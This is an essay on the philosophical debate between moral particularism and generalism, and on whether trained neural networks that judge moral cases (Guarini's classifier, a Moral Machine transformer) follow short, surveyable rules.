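Moral philosophers have long argued about whether good judgement depends on rules. *Generalists* hold that moral thinking needs principles, and *particularists* deny it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*, Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects two kinds of principle. An absolute principle settles whether an act is wrong, as in "Every act of breaking a promise is wrong." Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other considerations may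 outweigh it.

Dancy argues mainly from the *holism of reasons*, the doctrine that a consideration can count for something in one case and against it in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, it is a reason to believe the object is blue. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it as a protest. Holism is therefore a strong form of context sensitivity, in which context can reverse the effect of a consideration.

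This doesn't rule out a short rule. If every object is either red or blue, the drug example follows one exactly: the object is red if it looks red or the viewer has taken the drug, but not both. This rule is XOR, which no sum of separate weights can reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports that generalists make the same reply, pointing out that a principle can include the conditions under which a reason counts. For example, Kant arguably thought that promoting someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when the act is consistent with the moral law.

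Dancy first objects that a list of added conditions has no obvious end. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, unless someone extracted the promise by force, and so on. He also objects that the finished list would not itself be a reason. The absence of force allows the promise to count as a reason, but isn't a reason to keep it. This second objection matters to someone explaining why an act is right, but not to someone predicting a verdict, who can use any conditions that work. Examples can't settle whether the list ends, because each one shows only that the rule needs one more condition.

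According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, a chief motivation for particularism is that brilliant philosophers have searched for true principles throughout history without reaching wide agreement. That failure is rather weak evidence that there are none. Philosophers disagree about cases as well as principles, so no rule could satisfy all of them, even if each philosopher's own judgements followed a short rule. Someone studying a trained model at least has only one source of judgements to explain and can query it as often as necessary.

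### Learning from a finite number of cases

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from a judgement that changes as more facts come in. An act seems wrong because it breaks a promise, then right because breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again because more people died as a result. Their argument against particularism is that people learn the difference between right and wrong from a finite number of cases and then judge new ones. People could not do this unless right acts shared a pattern that the earlier cases had taught them to recognise.

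The argument is against the *shapelessness thesis*, the claim that the acts covered by a moral word have no natural feature in common. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends the thesis and concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have no compelling argument against it.

Dancy answers that we learn from experience a range of ways in which a feature can matter, and that these need no common core. The word "and", for example, joins two names in "John and Mary lifted the boulder", but does something quite different in "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand both uses without comparing them to a central meaning. Similarly, a judge learns from past cases what to look out for in a new one, but those cases don't determine the verdict. Dancy has also suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without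 principles.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith must be right that some pattern exists. If old cases carried no information about new ones, a learner would do no better than chance on the new cases. But their argument doesn't limit how long the pattern can be. For example, a large network's weights are a finite statement of everything it has learned, but there may be billions of them.

The same point counts against the most radical form of particularism. The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2007 that particularists are committed to the view that no finite formula can express how reasons combine into a verdict. A trained network cannot be an example of this, because its weights are such a formula. Networks could support only the weaker claim that the formula is too long for a person to survey.

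### Moral knowledge as a skill

Paul Churchland, in *Rules* (2015), argues that moral knowledge is a skill, stored in the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and compares it to skill at basketball. A novice can learn the rule "pass to the teammate with the best chance of scoring", but still has to recognise that teammate. Memorising 10,000 more rules wouldn't help, because the player could never find the relevant one in time. He also describes a relative who lost all use of language after a stroke but still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly.

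On this view, people judge a new situation by matching it to *prototypes*, which are typical situations learned from experience. A child who sees Johnny sneaking a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael immediately judges it to be theft. The child may be wrong, since Michael may have stolen it from Johnny earlier.

These examples are good evidence that people don't consult rules while they act, but they aren't evidence that no short rule describes what people do. Rumelhart and McClelland's network contained no rule for the past tense, but "add -ed" described much of its output. A basketball player also has to decide within a second, while an investigator can take weeks. Cecchini (2020), in *Problems for hard moral particularism*, adds that skilled activities have their own stable generalisations. For example, a cook adds pasta once the water boils, whatever the kind or quantity.

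Churchland's account gives one reason to expect long rules. If a model classifies each input by its nearest prototype, an accurate description may have to list the prototypes and define "nearest". Such a description is manageable for ten prototypes but not for 10,000, and the account doesn't determine how many there are.

### Guarini's network for moral cases

In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks by training one and looking inside it. The network, called the Moral Case Classifier, receives each case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 memory units that store the hidden units' previous activity, and one output unit. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die.

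| Case | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Jill kills Jack to make money | impermissible |
| Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge | impermissible |
| Jill kills Jack in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and many innocent lives are saved | permissible |

Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Training worked far better when the network received a target output after each part of a case instead of only at the end.

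Guarini modelled some cases on an argument by the philosopher Judith Thomson, who compared abortion after rape to disconnecting yourself from a violinist who needs your kidneys to survive. Guarini used four cases of each kind to train the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but not killing someone to escape one. The network then permitted all 33 test cases of letting someone die for this purpose and none of the 33 test cases of killing.

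To find out how it did this, Guarini tested the parts separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible with no motive or consequence given. When Guarini replaced the verb with an unfamiliar input and added freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. This suggests that killing counts against an act, that freedom from a burden counts for it, and that killing outweighs freedom from a burden when both are present. The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network may already have learned that classification from training on parts of cases.

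Guarini also compared the network's hidden activity for all 326 cases. The permissible and impermissible cases were on opposite sides along the direction in which this activity varied most. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally placed a case further towards the impermissible side. Self-defence and freedom from a burden generally had the opposite effect.

In one unusual case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, which also spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its hidden activity was closer to that of the permissible cases. Guarini concludes that some considerations in the case favour permissibility and others count against it, and that killing has more weight at the output than in the hidden layer. If the network treated the combination as an indivisible whole, the case's position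 between the two groups would be hard to explain. However, Guarini measured closeness with Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how widely each group is spread, so a case can count as closer to a group only because that group is more scattered. Guarini accepts that other measures might give different results, but argues that any measure of similarity would still depend on the parts of a case.

### Why the network gives particularists little support

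Guarini describes the network in terms of *weak contributory standards*. Under such a standard, a feature always counts in the same direction, but by an amount that can vary. For example, planning may make a murder worse, but may make killing in a just war less bad by keeping it under control. A standard can also have conditions that switch it on or off. If the list of these conditions is surveyable, so is the standard, even if nobody could list everything that affects its strength.

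The network therefore seems to have learned standards of the kind that Dancy rejects, although it can't state them. Guarini adds that it could hardly have judged the cases without any general tendencies. If the role of killing in one case carried no information about its role in the next, the network would be a lookup table and couldn't judge new cases. Dancy's version of holism avoids this problem by giving features a default direction that context can reverse. The remaining disagreement is about how often reversals happen and whether anyone could list the conditions for them.

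Guarini argues that some apparent reversals are not real. Suppose someone is stuck in the only exit from a cave, and the people inside can escape only by killing that person. In a second version, seriously wounding the person is enough, and in a third, they only have to ask the person to make an effort. The first version seems morally closer to the second than to the third. That would be odd if saving the others had cancelled the objection to killing, so the objection is probably still there but outweighed.

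Even if Guarini is right, weak contributory standards don't form a rule that predicts the network's answers. "Killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts for it" is consistent with either verdict when both are present. To predict the verdict, we also need to know how strongly each one counts. If that depends on context in too many ways to list, every standard could be surveyable even though no predictive rule is.

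This network is small enough to check on all 65,536 possible cases. For each of the 14 motives and consequences, an investigator could add it to the 32,768 cases that lack it and see whether the output ever moves in the wrong direction. Guarini's general tendencies could hide such reversals. The investigator could also fit a scorecard with 15 weights, one for each motive and consequence and one for the action, and measure how closely it matches the network across all the cases.

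Neither test would settle the larger debate. Dancy needs only one network that learns without principles, and finding one that seems to use them doesn't rule that out. The result may also come from the labels. If a few consistent standards determined which training cases were labeled permissible, a network that learned the cases well would probably reflect those standards.

The network also receives its cases already divided into morally relevant phrases, whereas people usually have to find the relevant features themselves. In Guarini's example, someone may come to see rape and slavery as similar because both violate autonomy, even though neither description mentions it. The network can't infer features like this, and inferring them may be much of what makes a moral rule hard to state. Guarini acknowledges that the results may not apply to more complex systems, and suggests a possible middle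 position in which features have strong tendencies that a learner needs in order to master the task, but too many exceptions to list in words.

### Choosing whom a self-driving car should save

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a larger network, a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters. They trained it on real human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million decisions on dilemmas involving self-driving cars. The model's input is how many characters of each of 23 types, such as doctors, criminals and cats, appear in each of two possible outcomes.

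The model correctly predicted 77.1% of people's choices on new scenarios, and a slightly larger version predicted 77.5%. Since people disagree about these dilemmas, even a perfect model of majority opinion would get many individual choices wrong. These figures measure how accurately the model predicts human choices, so they are no evidence about whether a short rule describes the model.

Another result is more informative. Goel and colleagues used comparisons between pairs of characters to estimate how much weight the model gives each type, with a man set to 1. They then calculated a score for each real scenario:

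z = Σ w_c · (number of c on the left) − Σ w_c · (number of c on the right)

Here w_c is the weight of character type c, and the model should prefer the side with the higher total. This prediction matched the model's choice in 92.1% of 350,000 test scenarios. The score favoured one particular side in 77.7% of scenarios. If the model chose that side about equally often, the score makes roughly 65% fewer errors than always guessing that side.

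A short rule, a table of 23 weights, describes most of this model's choices but fails on nearly 28,000 of the test scenarios. Some of these failures may come from badly estimated weights. Others may occur because the effect of one character depends on who else is present, or because a second child has less effect than the first.

The model's internals were harder to explain. Goel and colleagues found 45 neurons, out of 256 in part of the second layer, whose activity predicted which side the score favoured with 95.1% accuracy. Disabling them reduced the model's agreement with the score only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so most of the mechanism must be elsewhere, or the model must have substitutes for these neurons. An investigator who looked only for a small circuit might have given up, even though 23 weights predict most of the model's choices.

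### How much a failed search proves

Some possible behaviours have no rule short enough to survey. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no answer to every combination. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are only 100^1,000, or about 2^6,644, texts of 1,000 characters. Almost all of the possible behaviours therefore have no rule of that length, even if the rule may be wrong on 5% of inputs. But training doesn't choose behaviour at random. A model that handles new inputs well has learned some regularity, so we can't tell from this calculation whether a particular model has a short rule.

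A failed search is evidence only to the extent that the search would have succeeded if there had been a rule to find. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a surveyable rule exists, and let d be the probability that the search would find it if it does. After a failed search, the probability that a rule exists is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If there is a 50% chance that a rule exists, and the search had a 20% chance of finding it if it does, failing to find it lowers the probability that it exists only to about 44%. If the search had a 95% chance of finding it, failure lowers that probability to about 5%.

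If a search uses only one rule language, such as decision trees or lists of words, d may well be low, because a rule that is short in one language can be very long in another. Parity, for example, needs a very large decision tree but only a two-state automaton. The choice of variables also matters, since Gao and colleagues got much more faithful rules from variables inside a classifier than from literal words.

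*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) first modeled choices in the Moral Machine with a simple rule, that people add up the value of the characters on each side. This model predicted choices less well than a neural network did. The researchers then added moral principles and other features until the model, still readable, was about as accurate as the network. Someone who had stopped after the first attempt might have wrongly concluded that only a neural network could predict these choices well.

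Trying several languages helps only if they are really different, since five versions of a decision tree will tend to miss the same rules. It is better to estimate d directly by training similar models to follow known rules of various lengths and running the same search on them, as Liu and Yang did when they planted flaws in clinical models to test their auditor. If the search finds nearly all the planted rules with up to 50 conditions but finds nothing in the model under study, that is good evidence that the model has no such rule in that language. But planted rules may be easier to find than those a model learns from ordinary data, which would make the estimate of d too high.

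Some evidence applies to every rule language. Priest's rewritten complaints, for example, limit the fidelity of any rule that refers only to the facts of a complaint, whatever form the rule takes, but not of rules that use additional variables.

A large surrogate can help show whether a variable is missing or the rule is too long. Suppose the best short rules in several very different languages all level off at 85% fidelity, while a large surrogate with the same variables reaches 99% on held-out inputs. Then the variables are sufficient, and the rule is probably too long. If the surrogate also levels off at 85%, the likely causes are a missing variable or random variation in the model, and the failure of the short rules is little evidence about the rule's length.

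Even strong evidence of this kind supports only a limited conclusion, such as "no rule with fewer than 50 conditions on these variables has more than 90% fidelity." No search can rule out a short rule that depends on a concept nobody has thought of yet, because a new concept can make a long rule short. For example, someone without the concept of autonomy has to list rape, slavery and many other wrongs separately, but a single condition about autonomy may cover them.
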